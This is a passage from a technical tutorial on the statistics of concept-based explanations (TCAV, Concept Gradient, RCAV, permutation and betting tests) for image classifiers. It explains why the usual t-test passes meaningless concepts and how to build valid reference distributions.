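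The bracketed term is the distance travelled along the concept, and the integral is the average derivative along that path. In the zebra example, using the logit instead of the probability, the derivative is −0.01 over the first half of the path from 0 to 1 and 4.99 over the second half. The average is 2.49, the correct effect.

If the baseline is the input's own activation with some of the concept removed, $a' = a - \lambda v$ with $v$ of length 1, the integral reduces to $P_k(a) - P_k(a - \lambda v)$. This is again a finite step, but a backward one of size $\lambda$, and it can give a different result from a forward step. For the zebra photographs at $t = 0$, a backward step of 1 gives −0.01, so this baseline would not show the large effect of adding stripes.

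Schrouff and colleagues tested the method on a network that distinguishes horizontal bars from vertical ones. The bars were red or green, independently of their orientation, and recolouring a bar changed the network's output by only 0.0011 on average. Colour was still significant under TCAV in two of the three layers, while its integrated score stayed close to 0. Integration explains only part of this difference, because they also averaged the integrated scores instead of counting signs. Counting signs ignores the size of the derivatives, which were smaller for colour than for orientation.

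The main drawback is that the result depends on the baseline. Another experiment compared a network trained to recognise objects with one trained to recognise scenes, subtracting the highest score for "backpack" in the scene network from its score in the object network. In the last layer of a ResNet-50, the median difference was 0.75 with part of the concept removed, 0.18 with a black image, and 0.05 with a baseline chosen to make the network maximally uncertain. All three correctly show that backpacks matter more to the object network, but the size of the difference means little unless the baseline is reported.

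The scores also shrink in wide layers, where CAVs from different samples tend to point in different directions. When Schrouff and colleagues cut the number of training examples per activation from 30 to 0.1, the difference between networks in the bars experiment fell from about 45% to 15%.

Removing a concept from the activation doesn't necessarily correspond to removing it from the picture. Researchers could find an image that looked identical to the original and got the same prediction from the network, although the CAV's classifier now gave the opposite output for the concept.

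### When one direction doesn't fit the concept

Finite steps and path integrals deal with curvature in the layers after the CAV, but both still assume that the concept has the same direction for every input. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) examined this assumption for 24 families of concepts in language models. Where a model represented a concept non-linearly, adding the concept's direction had no effect on the probability of the target word. A finite-step test would therefore miss such a concept.

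Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, let the direction vary. They fine-tune a copy of the network to predict the concept, which gives a concept function $g$ that needn't be linear. For one concept, with both gradients taken at the same activation, the score is

$$\text{CG}(x) = \frac{\nabla g(x) \cdot \nabla h_k(x)}{\lVert \nabla g(x) \rVert^2}$$

This estimates how much the logit changes per unit of the concept. If $g$ is linear, its gradient is the CAV up to a scale factor, so every sign and the TCAV score stay the same.

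In a small synthetic test where the true effect of each concept was known, Concept Gradient had a mean squared error of 0.0036, compared with 0.0347 for the best of three CAV layers. Part of that gap may come from units, since a CAV of length 1 doesn't measure change per unit of the concept.

Bai and colleagues also used photographs of 200 kinds of bird, labelled with 112 attributes such as bill shape. They ranked the attributes by importance for each photograph and checked what share of the bird's actual attributes were in the top 30. For an Inception-v3 network, the share was 98% with Concept Gradient and 73% with TCAV. However, a method can score well on this test by listing attributes the bird has, even if the network didn't use them to identify it. The result is therefore weaker evidence than the test with edited images, which measured effects on the prediction.

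Concept Gradient needs enough labelled examples to fine-tune a second network, and the analyst must decide how many layers to retrain. It is also still a derivative, so in the zebra example, where the concept is the distance $t$, it gives −0.01, the same wrong answer as TCAV.

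## Why the t-test passes meaningless concepts

Even in a layer with no saturation and a good linear approximation, a set of random photographs can pass the t-test, and with enough runs it almost always will. Each run redraws the random set but reuses the concept set, the class inputs and the network. Any peculiarity of the concept pictures therefore affects every run, but the test assumes the runs are independent.

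Kim and colleagues expected meaningful concepts to give consistent scores. That may well be true, but the test relies on the converse, that only meaningful concepts give consistent scores. A meaningless concept set can also give consistent scores if the analyst uses the same pictures every time.

### One concept set, many runs

Training 500 CAVs from one concept set is like weighing one man 500 times. You would know his weight very precisely, but you would still know almost nothing about whether men weigh more than women. Treating the 500 readings as if they came from 500 men is a mistake biologists call pseudoreplication.

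A simple model separates what changes between runs from what doesn't. Write the TCAV score of run $r$ as

$$T_r = 0.5 + a + e_r$$

Here $a$ depends on the concept set, so it is the same in every run, while $e_r$ varies with the random set. Over infinitely many runs, the average score would be $0.5 + a$. For "striped", $a$ combines the effect of stripes with chance features of the chosen pictures, whereas for a random concept it reflects only those chance features.

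Let $\sigma_a$ be the standard deviation of $a$ across random concepts, and $\sigma_e$ the standard deviation of $e_r$ across runs. The average of $n$ runs then varies from one random concept to another with variance

$$\sigma_a^2 + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{n}$$

The t-test's standard error, $s/\sqrt{n}$, estimates only the square root of the second term. Adding runs shrinks that term towards zero but doesn't change $\sigma_a^2$. The test therefore becomes more likely to reject the hypothesis that $a$ is exactly zero, which is false for nearly every set of pictures, random or not.

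The $1/n$ behaviour is sound under the assumption used to derive it. Wenkmann and Garreau explicitly assume for the multi-run score that the concept examples are fixed and only the random examples vary, so the runs are independent given one concept set. *α-TCAV*, however, treats the concept examples as a random sample as well. An analyst needs this view to ask whether a different set of pictures would have given the same answer.

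### How many random concepts pass

To see how large the problem can be, take $\sigma_a = 0.2$ and $\sigma_e = 0.1$. These values are invented. With 10 runs and a 5% threshold, the calculation has four steps:

1. The standard error is $0.1/\sqrt{10} = 0.0316$.
2. The critical value of t for 10 runs is 2.262, so an average is significant if it lies more than $2.262 \times 0.0316 = 0.0715$ from 0.5.
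3. Across random concepts, the average really varies with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.2^2 + 0.1^2/10} = 0.2025$.
4. The cut-off is therefore only $0.0715/0.2025 = 0.353$ standard deviations from the centre, and a normally distributed quantity lands further out than that about 72% of the time.

So the test declares 72% of meaningless concepts significant, when the analyst expects 5%. The same steps give the other rows of the table.

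| Runs | Standard error | Smallest significant distance from 0.5 | Random concepts declared significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, as in Li's zebra example | 0.0316 | 0.072 | 72% |
| 30, as in the work of Nicolson and colleagues | 0.0183 | 0.037 | 85% |
| 500, as in the original paper | 0.0045 | 0.009 | 96.5% |

With 500 runs, an average of 0.51 is significant. The Bonferroni correction that Kim and colleagues applied would lower the last figure only from 96.5% to 96%, because it changes the threshold but not the standard error.

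The calculation assumes that $a$ and $e_r$ are normally distributed, which can't be exactly right for scores confined between 0 and 1. It also gives every concept the same spread between runs and treats the estimated standard deviation $s$ as if it always equalled 0.1. Allowing $s$ to vary raises the figure for 10 runs to 73% and barely changes the others.

The choice of $\sigma_a$ matters more. Only the ratio of $\sigma_a$ to $\sigma_e$ affects the result. If $\sigma_a$ were 0.05 instead of 0.2, the test would pass about 23% of random concepts with 10 runs and 86% with 500. Even if $\sigma_a$ were 0.01, a tenth of the spread between runs, the test would pass about 42% with 500 runs. When the fixed component is small, the test therefore passes far fewer random concepts with a few runs than with the hundreds originally advised.

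Another way to express the problem is to ask how many independent scores the runs are worth. Two runs of the same random concept have a correlation of

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_e^2} = \frac{0.04}{0.05} = 0.8$$

and $n$ runs with that correlation contain as much information about random concepts in general as $n/(1 + (n-1)\rho)$ independent scores. For 10 runs this comes to 1.22, and for 500 runs to 1.25. The other 490 runs add almost nothing.

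### An example without invented spreads

It's fair to ask whether $a$ is anything more than a device for making the t-test look bad. The simplest kind of CAV shows where it comes from. If the CAV is the difference between the average activation of the concept set, $\bar{c}$, and that of the random set, $\bar{z}_r$, an input with gradient $g$ has the sensitivity

$$S_r = g \cdot \bar{c} - g \cdot \bar{z}_r$$

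The term $g \cdot \bar{c}$ is the same in every run. If the "concept" is really a random set of the same size from the same pool, both terms of the sensitivity have the same variance across draws. Half of the sensitivity's variance then comes from the choice of concept images, which the analyst makes only once.

In a saturated layer, every photograph has the same gradient $g$, so a run scores 1 if $g \cdot \bar{c}$ exceeds $g \cdot \bar{z}_r$, and 0 otherwise. Ten runs with a random concept compare one value of $g \cdot \bar{c}$ with ten values of $g \cdot \bar{z}_r$. All eleven values come from the same kind of draw, so the concept's value is equally likely to have any rank among them. The number of runs that score 1 is therefore equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 10.

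The t-test is significant if at least nine of the ten runs agree. If all ten agree, t is undefined, but few people would read ten identical scores as no effect. The number of runs in a given direction has eleven equally likely values, and four of them (0, 1, 9 and 10) qualify, so a meaningless concept passes 36% of the time. Eight of ten narrowly misses significance, with a t of 2.25. With 30 runs, 20 of 31 outcomes qualify (65%), and with 500 runs, 458 of 501 do (91%). These figures don't assume a normal distribution or a value of $\sigma_a$.

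The argument also explains the appeal of 0.5 as a null value. Averaged over many random concepts, the score is 0.5, and exactly so in the counting example. Wenkmann and Garreau describe 0.5 as the score expected by chance from a random direction, and *SPACE* gives it as the expected score for random image patches. Both are right about the average over many concepts, but each random concept has its own long-run average, which in the counting example is as likely to be near 0.05 or 0.95 as near 0.5.

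Larger random sets don't help either. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend them for stabilising the CAV, and they do reduce its variation between runs, but only by averaging out chance variation in the random pictures. A typical concept in Broden, a widely used library of labelled concept images, has about 50 examples. If each run compares 300 random pictures with a concept made of 50 randomly chosen pictures, the concept pictures contribute six times as much variance to the difference in averages as the other 300 do. The scores then look very stable, and significant t-test results become even more likely.

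Redrawing the concept pictures would let $a$ vary between runs. *SPACE* partly does this by using a sample of the concept's examples instead of the whole collection. How much this helps depends on the size of the collection. Each texture concept in Captum's tutorial *TCAV Image* has 120 images. If an analyst drew 60 of them for each run, half the variance that the concept pictures contribute would still be common to all runs, because every sample would come from the same 120.

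### Comparing with random concepts isn't enough

The Welch's t-test that Nicolson and colleagues used takes into account the variation between random concepts, but it can still pass most meaningless concepts.

Suppose an analyst does 30 runs with one random concept and compares them with 30 scores that each come from a fresh random concept. The spreads are the invented ones used earlier. The scores in the comparison group vary through both $a$ and $e_r$, so their variance is $0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05$, and the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

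$$\sqrt{\frac{0.01}{30} + \frac{0.05}{30}} = 0.0447$$

The critical value is about 2.02, so a difference of more than 0.090 is significant. But the concept under test also has its own $a$, so the difference actually varies with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.04 + 0.002} = 0.205$. The cut-off is 0.44 standard deviations, so about 66% of random concepts exceed it. The 0.01 threshold that Nicolson and colleagues used would reduce this to about 56%. With 500 scores in each group and the 5% threshold, it would rise to 91%.

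Welch's test compares two averages, but the analyst wants to know whether one concept stands out from individual random concepts. In this illustration, a random concept with a long-run average of 0.6 is half a standard deviation from the centre, and about 62% of random concepts lie further out. It will still come out significant under Welch's test more often than not, because the average of 30 random concepts varies much less than a single random concept does. The right comparison is with the spread of individual random concepts, 0.2 here, which is the kind of spread a permutation test is meant to capture.

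The 66% also assumes that the comparison scores are independent, which may not hold in practice. Nicolson and colleagues form their random CAVs from pairs of random sets. Nine sets can make 36 pairs, but each set then appears in eight of them. The problem is worse if an analyst chooses one random concept and pairs it with 30 different random sets, because each group then has its own fixed component. Welch's test would then find a significant difference about 86% of the time.

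### Sharks and aprons

The arithmetic shows what could happen with assumed spreads. For real networks, the main evidence comes from *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, the paper that introduced RCAV. The paper tested negative controls, which are combinations of concept and class where a sound test should find nothing. It used GoogleNet, a network trained to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The researchers tested colour concepts for the class "apron" and texture concepts for "great white shark" in five layers spaced evenly through the network. They counted every significant result as a false positive.

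RCAV's own test is a permutation test. It shuffles the image labels, trains new CAVs on the shuffled data, and measures how often these meaningless CAVs score at least as far from neutral as the real one. The table shows the share of significant results before and after a Bonferroni correction.

| Negative control | TCAV with t-test, before | TCAV with t-test, after | RCAV, before | RCAV, after |
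|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour for aprons | 100% | 100% | 5% | 0% |
| Texture for sharks | 100% | 100% | 13% | 0% |

TCAV's t-test was significant for every concept in every layer, so passing it gives no information about whether a concept is meaningful. The researchers also rebuilt two experiments from the original TCAV paper, and again every TCAV result was significant.

Their explanation is that the scores of CAVs from shuffled labels aren't normally distributed and that the t-test underestimates how much those scores vary. The second part agrees with the variance model and is probably more important. An average over hundreds of runs is close to normally distributed even if the individual scores aren't, but adding runs doesn't capture the variation between concept sets that the analyst never sampled.

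RCAV differs from TCAV in its score as well as its test, because it takes a finite step and measures the change in probability. To separate the two changes, the researchers repeated the shark control with each combination of score and test. They added an intermediate test that compares the concept with random directions of length 1. These are the percentages before correction:

| Test | TCAV's score | RCAV's score |
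|---|---|---|
| t-test | 100% | 93% |
| Comparison with random directions | 80% | 40% |
| Permutation test | 60% | 13% |

Replacing only the t-test lowers the rate to 60%, which is still far too high if texture is really irrelevant to sharks, and changing only the score hardly helps. Making both changes lowers the rate to 13%. The headline comparison between 100% and 13% therefore overstates what an analyst would gain by keeping the TCAV score and replacing the t-test.

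The experiment is also small. The paper doesn't give the number of tests, but all six shark percentages are consistent with 15 tests, which three textures in five layers would produce, and the colour results are consistent with 20. If there were 15 shark tests, 13% means 2 of them. A test with a true false positive rate of 5% would produce at least two false positives in 15 about 17% of the time, so the figure isn't evidence that RCAV's test is faulty. Even 15 passes out of 15 would be compatible with a true rate as low as 78%. Both calculations assume that the tests are independent, but they aren't, because the layers belong to one network and the textures share images. The researchers trained each CAV to separate one concept from the others in the experiment.

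A more serious doubt is whether the controls are negative at all. The researchers chose classes that seemed unrelated to the concepts, but they acknowledge that nobody knows whether GoogleNet uses texture for sharks or colour for aprons. A network can also use a texture to rule a class out. Bold stripes are decent evidence against a shark, so a negative sensitivity to stripes could be a real effect. Some of the supposed false positives may therefore be correct, which might explain why the permutation test still rejected the null hypothesis 60% of the time with TCAV's score.

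Running the test on an untrained network would avoid the guesswork, since that network has learned nothing about sharks. The paper discusses this control in a footnote, with the objection that linear classifiers often separate concepts less accurately in an untrained network, so a low false positive rate there might not carry over to trained ones. That is a reason for caution about a low rate, but a t-test that passed every concept in an untrained network would still be hard to defend.

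No one seems to have published a repeat of the shark and apron controls. The closest experiment is the one by Schrouff and colleagues with red and green bars, where the researchers could measure the effect of colour directly. Even there, the significant result for colour isn't a clear-cut false positive, because a tiny effect with a consistent sign gives a TCAV score that truly differs from 0.5.

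Some concepts do fail the t-test, such as "dotted" in both the original paper and Li's zebra example. The 100% figure is best read as the result for two controls in one network, not as TCAV's general false positive rate. The case against the t-test doesn't depend on that figure, because the counting argument for saturated layers holds without any experiment.

### The question the t-test does answer

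The t-test is a reasonable way to check something narrower, which is whether the average score over random sets differs from 0.5 for this concept set, these class inputs and this network. If $a$ is exactly zero, the test rejects about 5% of the time, as it should, with either 10 runs or 500.

Testing whether the average score differs from 0.5 is sometimes useful. A single run might score 0.7 because of an odd random set, and repeated runs can rule that out. If 500 runs with a standard deviation of 0.1 give a non-significant result, their average lies within 0.009 of 0.5, and the analyst can conclude that this concept set has no consistent positive or negative balance across the class. The average's distance from 0.5 is more useful here than the p-value, because with so many runs even an average of 0.51 can be significant.

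Even the narrow version needs fresh random pictures for each run. With 50 pictures in each random set, 500 runs without overlap would need 25,000 pictures. Wenkmann and Garreau drew their image sets from a pool of 1,000. Their largest setting used 50 CAVs with 300 random pictures each, so each picture in the pool appeared 15 times on average. Such runs are independent samples from the pool, but any peculiarity of the pool affects all of them, just as a peculiarity of the concept set does.

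Whether reusing the network matters depends on the claim. A hospital can reasonably test only the network it has installed, but a researcher who claims that a kind of network relies on a concept needs to train several, because repeated runs on one network don't show how another would turn out. *Can We Trust Concept Based ECG Explanations* reports such a test for a network that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, from recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The researchers trained the same architecture five times from different random starting weights and examined nine combinations of concept and network depth. Three gave consistent results across the five networks, two were inconclusive, and four showed signs that the direction of the effect was unstable.

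## Building a test with a valid reference distribution

An analyst can test whether "striped" stands out from meaningless concepts by ranking its TCAV score among theirs. This test doesn't require a standard error or normally distributed scores. The analyst can make the meaningless concepts by drawing sets of random pictures or by shuffling the labels of the pictures already in use.

### Ranking a concept among random ones

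Suppose the concept set has 50 pictures and the analyst uses ten runs.

1. Draw $K$ random concepts of 50 pictures each, from the same pool as the random sets and without using any picture twice.
2. Compute a multi-run score for each random concept in exactly the same way as for the real one, with the same layer, class inputs, classifier settings and number of runs.
3. Measure how far each score lies from 0.5, in either direction.
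4. Count the random concepts that lie at least as far from 0.5 as the real concept. Call this number $b$.
5. Compute the p-value:

$$p = \frac{1 + b}{K + 1}$$

If the real concept were another random set, its distance from 0.5 would be equally likely to take any of the $K + 1$ places in the ranking. It would rank first with probability $1/(K+1)$, in the top two with probability $2/(K+1)$, and so on, which gives the formula.

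The smallest possible p-value is therefore $1/(K+1)$. With 19 random concepts it is exactly 0.05, so a test that rejects at $p \le 0.05$ needs at least 19. In a similar comparison, Rahman and colleagues ranked melanoma classifiers against 18 classifiers trained on shuffled diagnoses. Their smallest possible p-value was 1/19, or about 0.053, so they described the results as percentile checks and not as tests at the 0.05 level.

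In an illustration with 19 invented multi-run scores, "striped" scores 0.93, which is 0.43 from neutral, and "dotted" scores 0.74, which is 0.24 from neutral.

| Distance from 0.5 | Scores of random concepts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 0.43 or more | none | 0 |
| 0.24 to 0.42 | 0.12, 0.22, 0.76, 0.79, 0.85 | 5 |
| less than 0.24 | 0.27, 0.31, 0.36, 0.40, 0.43, 0.46, 0.49, 0.52, 0.54, 0.57, 0.61, 0.64, 0.68, 0.71 | 14 |

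None of the 19 random concepts is as extreme as "striped", so the p-value for "striped" is 1/20, or 0.05. Five are at least as extreme as "dotted", so the p-value for "dotted" is 6/20, or 0.30. If each concept's scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 across the ten runs, the t-test against 0.5 gives "dotted" a t-statistic of 7.6 and a p-value far below 0.001. With the same test, 13 of the 19 random concepts are also significant.

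Nineteen random concepts are the bare minimum, because a single one more extreme than the tested concept then prevents significance. The invented scores have a standard deviation of about 0.2. If random concepts in general follow a normal distribution with that spread, about 3.4% of them lie further out than "striped". With a fresh set of 19, "striped" would therefore reach significance only about half the time. With 99, up to four may lie further out, and "striped" would reach significance about three times in four.

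The random concepts must go through the same pipeline as the real one, or the ranking isn't fair. Three differences are easy to introduce by accident:

- **Set size.** Random concepts with more pictures than the real one produce scores that are too close together, so an ordinary concept looks extreme.
- **Number of runs.** Averaging over more runs removes more noise. If the random concepts get 30 runs each and the real concept gets one, the real score is noisier than the scores it is ranked against.
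- **Selection.** An analyst might discard CAVs with low accuracy, or pick the layer where the "striped" classifier works best. The analyst then has to make the same choice separately for every random concept.

Twenty concepts with ten runs each need 200 CAVs, but the analyst computes the gradients of the class inputs only once because they don't depend on the CAV. If all the concepts share the same ten random sets, the procedure needs 950 pictures for the random concepts and 500 for the random sets. Sharing is fair because the real concept's CAVs are trained against the same sets.

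### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test makes its meaningless concepts from the pictures at hand. In its simplest form, with one random set, it works like this:

1. Combine the concept set and the random set.
2. Shuffle the labels, so that 50 of the pictures count as the "concept" whatever they show.
3. Train a CAV on the shuffled labels and compute its score.
4. Repeat this $K$ times, then rank the real score as before.

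RCAV does this with 500 shuffles. To save time, it stops as soon as a non-significant result is certain. With the p-value formula above, that happens once 25 shuffled scores are at least as extreme as the real one, because p is then at least 26/501, or about 0.052. An analyst who stops there can report only that p is above 0.05.

For the multi-run score, shuffling the labels separately within each run and averaging the shuffled scores gives a reference distribution that is too narrow. Each shuffled average combines ten unrelated pretend concepts, while the real score averages ten runs of one concept. In the earlier illustration, where random concepts had a standard deviation of 0.2 and runs had one of 0.1, the shuffled averages would have a standard deviation of only 0.07, compared with 0.20 for ten-run averages of random concepts. About 49% of meaningless concepts would then pass at the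 5% level.

The remedy is to shuffle the pictures once for all ten runs. The analyst pools the 50 concept pictures with the 500 random pictures, picks 50 of the 550 as the pretend concept, and divides the rest into ten random sets. The pretend concept then stays fixed across the runs, as the real one does.

Shuffling needs no extra pictures, which helps when suitable ones are scarce. Its main drawback is that the shuffled sets still contain striped pictures. With 50 striped and 50 random pictures, the pretend concept usually gets between 22 and 28 striped ones, so its CAV points slightly towards or away from stripes. If stripes strongly affect the network's output, this can move the shuffled scores away from 0.5 and make the real effect harder to detect.

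Very small sets also limit how low p can go. There are 20 ways to split six pictures into two groups of three, but swapping the groups reverses the CAV and doesn't change the score's distance from 0.5. There are therefore only ten distinct results, and p can't be lower than 0.1. With 50 pictures in each group, there are so many distinct splits that this limit doesn't matter.

Both procedures also assume that the pictures are independent. If an analyst cuts 50 striped patches from 10 photographs, patches from the same photograph resemble each other, and the concept set can behave more like 10 pictures than 50. Random concepts made of 50 separate photographs would vary too little for a fair comparison. The analyst should cut the random patches the same way and keep patches from the same photograph together when shuffling.

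### Why the p-value can't be zero

The formula in *Robust Semantic Interpretability* leaves out the added ones. It divides the number of shuffled scores at least as extreme as the real one by the number of shuffles:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{b}{K}$$

If none of the 500 shuffled scores is that extreme, $\hat{p}$ is 0. Taken literally, this means that a meaningless concept could never produce such a score, which 500 shuffles can't establish.

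Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, worked out the consequences for genetics, where the same mistake was common. If the null hypothesis is true and there are no ties, $b$ is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to $K$. The false positive rate of a test that uses $\hat{p}$ is therefore

$$P(\hat{p} \le \alpha) = \frac{\lfloor K\alpha \rfloor + 1}{K + 1}$$

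where the brackets mean rounding down. With 20 shuffles and a threshold of 0.05, this is 2/21, or 9.5%, nearly twice the intended rate. With RCAV's 500 shuffles it is 5.2%, so the omission hardly matters at that threshold. It matters more at strict ones. At 0.001, the rate with 500 shuffles is 1/501, twice what it should be.

A p-value of zero is most dangerous when there are many tests, because it stays significant after any multiple-testing correction. Phipson and Smyth give the example of testing 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each. Even if no gene had any effect, about 30 would get a p-value of exactly zero and remain significant however strict the threshold.

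Adding the ones counts the real labelling as one of the possible labellings. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the p-value is exact when every shuffle is a distinct split and none repeats the original. When shuffles can repeat, the formula gives a p-value slightly higher than necessary, which makes the test conservative. For a one-sided test with two groups of five and 100 random shuffles, the smallest exact p-value is 0.0080, while the formula gives 0.0099.

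### What a rejection means

If the reference distribution comes from random concepts, the null hypothesis is that the concept set is no different from another random draw from the pool. If it comes from shuffled labels, the null hypothesis is that the labels "concept" and "random" could be exchanged without changing the distribution of scores. Rejecting either one is evidence that the CAV has an unusual effect on the class logit, but it doesn't show that the intended concept, such as stripes, is the reason.

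Suppose the striped pictures are close-ups of fabric from a catalogue, while the random pictures are holiday snapshots. The CAV may point towards flat, evenly lit pictures with no background. If the network responds to those features, "striped" can score higher than every random concept, because the random concepts all consist of snapshots. Adding more random concepts would only make the misleading result more certain.

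The obvious remedy is to match the random pictures to the concept pictures in everything except the concept. If the concept pictures are fabric close-ups, the random pictures should be close-ups of plain or differently patterned fabric from the same catalogue. The random concepts must also come from this matched pool. If the analyst matched the pictures in pairs, the shuffle should swap labels only within pairs, so that every pretend concept is matched too.

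RCAV does some of this matching by contrasting each concept with the others in the experiment. When striped, dotted and zigzagged pictures all come from the same texture library, a style they share can't explain the difference between them. But the result is then relative to those alternatives, so adding a fourth texture would change what the "striped" CAV means.

Matching can also cause problems. Nicolson and colleagues trained CAVs for medical concepts in photographs of skin lesions. The classifiers were only 50 to 65% accurate with random lesions as the contrast, so the researchers switched to lesions that experts had labelled as lacking the concept. This raised accuracy to between 60 and 75%, but CAVs with opposite meanings, such as regular and irregular vascular structures, now often resembled each other more than any other CAVs did, probably because they shared the same contrast pictures.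 The researchers concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could produce meaningful TCAV scores.

Rahman and colleagues show that good matching is difficult. To train the classifiers that served as their positive controls, they paired images that differed in one skin feature but were similar in six others. No other feature differed by more than 0.158 standard deviations according to the labels used for matching, but some differed by as much as 0.90 when a second model labeled the same images. Matching also reduces the amount of usable data. With the second model's labels, one feature yielded only 37 training pairs, below their minimum of 50.

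Matching therefore needs a check, and a negative control is the most direct one. For "striped", the analyst could run the same test on plain fabric from the same catalogue. If plain fabric also passes, the catalogue's style is a likely explanation for both results. Random snapshots would be a less informative control because they can't reveal a problem with catalogue pictures.

A control can also replace the network instead of the concept. Rahman and colleagues did this by training 18 classifiers on shuffled diagnoses. Their main audit edits images and doesn't use TCAV, but the results are a useful warning. The ordinary significance test still found a positive effect in 13% of the cases it examined in these classifiers. The researchers attribute this to treating each generated series of images as an independent observation, when the independent unit was the classifier. Their ranking-based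 rule for recognising a pigmentation detector would also have accepted four of the 18. A correct result on a single negative control is therefore only weak reassurance.

### When every score is equally extreme

In a saturated layer, where every run scores exactly 0 or 1, the single-run rank test can never reject. The real concept lies 0.5 from neutral, and so does every random concept. All $K$ of them count as at least as extreme, so

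$$p = \frac{1 + K}{K + 1} = 1$$

Counting only the random concepts that are strictly more extreme is worse, because $b$ is then always 0 and, with 19 random concepts, every concept passes at 0.05, including the meaningless ones.

The multi-run score can avoid this problem, but it takes more runs than an analyst might expect. As *α-TCAV* points out, each run then contributes either 0 or 1, so the average of $n$ runs can only be 0, $1/n$, $2/n$ and so on up to 1. For a random concept, these values are all equally likely, as in the counting example for the t-test, so the chance that all $n$ runs agree is $2/(n+1)$.

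| Runs | Random concepts whose runs all agree |
|---|---|
| 10 | 18% |
| 30 | 6.5% |
| 39 | 5% |
| 99 | 2% |

Even a concept that scores 1 in all ten runs ties with about 18% of random concepts, so with many random concepts its p-value settles near 0.18, however strong its effect. The analyst needs at least 39 runs before a perfect score can be expected to reach a p-value of 0.05, and more for some margin.

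A statistic that keeps the size of the effect is more efficient. In a saturated layer, the analyst can average $w_k \cdot v$ over the runs, using CAVs of length 1, and rank the absolute value of that average among the values for random concepts. Ties almost never occur, so 19 random concepts can be enough again. Magnitudes are usually hard to compare between layers or networks, but here every value comes from the same layer and class weights.

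### Testing by betting

Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, took a different route. They don't use derivatives at all. For each image, they measure how much of a concept its activation contains, by taking the dot product of the activation and a concept vector. The vector can be a CAV, or it can come from a vision-language model such as CLIP, which places pictures and text in the same space. They then test whether the amount of the concept is statistically related to the network's output, under three different null hypotheses:

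- **Global:** across all images, the output is independent of the amount of the concept.
- **Global conditional:** the output is independent of the concept once the amounts of the other listed concepts are known. "Stick" may be related to "dog" in general, for example, but add nothing once "tail" and "paws" are known.
- **Local conditional:** for one image, fixing the concept at its observed amount doesn't change the distribution of the output, given some of the image's other concepts.

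The evidence accumulates as winnings in a game. The analyst starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the null hypothesis at every step. With a stake $\beta_t$ and a payoff $\kappa_t$, both between −1 and 1, the wealth becomes

$$W_t = W_{t-1}(1 + \beta_t \kappa_t)$$

For the global test, each bet uses two images. The analyst swaps their concept amounts, so that each output is paired with the other image's amount. If output and concept are independent, the swapped pairs have the same distribution as the real ones. The analyst then scores both sets of pairs with a function fitted to earlier images to distinguish real pairs from swapped ones, and the payoff is positive when the real pairs score higher.

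If the null hypothesis is true, the payoff averages zero, so the wealth is not expected to grow. The probability that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$, so the analyst rejects at a wealth of 20 for a 5% test. For example, a stake of 0.5 and a payoff of 0.4 multiply the wealth by 1.2, and 17 such wins in a row bring it to about 22. *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting* (2021) explains that this counts as evidence because anyone who believes a hypothesis should be willing to accept bets that are fair under it. *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) adds that betting allows a more opportunistic analysis than conventional testing. The analyst can check the wealth after every bet and stop on reaching 20, whereas repeatedly checking an ordinary p-value inflates false positives.

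Besides a set of images, the conditional tests need a good model of how the concepts occur together. To test "stick" given "tail" and "paws", for example, the analyst has to draw realistic amounts of "stick" for given amounts of the other two. *Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models* (2026), which isn't about concepts in particular, analyses how far an inaccurate model can inflate the evidence and develops a more reliable version of the test. The results also depend on how the test compares distributions. In Teneggi and Sulam's synthetic experiments, a linear comparison almost never rejected the global conditional hypothesis, even when it was false.

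With a more flexible comparison, Teneggi and Sulam's tests kept the rate of false rejections within the intended 5% on simulated data, where the truth was known, and they rejected faster when the relationship was stronger. Teneggi and Sulam therefore rank concepts by how quickly the test rejects, although they say that guarantees about rejection times are still an open question. The ranking can also be wrong when there is little data. In an experiment with a network that counted coloured digits, the conditional test needed more than 100 samples to rank a relevant digit above an irrelevant one.

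The results on real photographs are harder to interpret. For each of ten animal species, the researchers tested 20 attributes, ten that the animal has and ten that it lacks, and measured what fraction of the ten top-ranked attributes the animal had. The global test scored 0.65, the global conditional test 0.57, and a linear model trained on the concepts 0.53. Random ordering would average 0.5. These scores are an imperfect measure of accuracy because an attribute that the animal lacks can also matter to a classifier. The local test scored 0.93 on bird photographs, but the attributes present in that experiment were the ones most distinctive of each species.

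The main issue in choosing between this method and TCAV is that rejecting the global null hypothesis is evidence that a concept and the output are statistically related, but not that moving towards the concept would change the output. For example, if a classifier recognises zebras only by their manes, the strength of "striped" still predicts its output because striped animals tend to have such manes, even if a step towards stripes wouldn't change the logit. Teneggi and Sulam prove a version of this for linear classifiers: a concept vector at right angles to the classifier's weights can still be related to the output.

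Even a random direction will usually have some relation to the output, because the output and the concept amount both come from the same activation. With enough images, the global test should detect that relation too. An analyst who wants to know whether "striped" is more than a random direction therefore still needs random concepts, and could rank the rejection time for "striped" among theirs.

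## How many examples, runs and class inputs are enough

An analyst can make a TCAV result more reliable by collecting more concept pictures, drawing more random pictures, repeating the run, using more zebra photographs or retraining the network. Each reduces a different error, so doing a lot of one can't make up for doing too little of another.

| More of these | Reduces | Doesn't reduce |
|---|---|---|
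| Concept pictures | the influence of chance features in the concept set | a bias that all the concept pictures share |
| Random pictures per run | differences between the CAVs of different runs | the influence of the concept set |
| Runs | noise from the random sets in the multi-run score | the influence of the concept set or the choice of class inputs |
| Class inputs | sampling error in the fraction that the score counts | error in the CAV |
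| Trained networks | doubt about whether another copy would behave the same way | error from the choice of pictures |

### How quickly a CAV settles

The arithmetic is easiest for a CAV that is the difference between two average activations, one over $M$ concept pictures and one over $N$ random pictures. *α-TCAV* gives its covariance matrix as

$$\text{Cov}(v) = \frac{\Sigma_c}{M} + \frac{\Sigma_z}{N}$$

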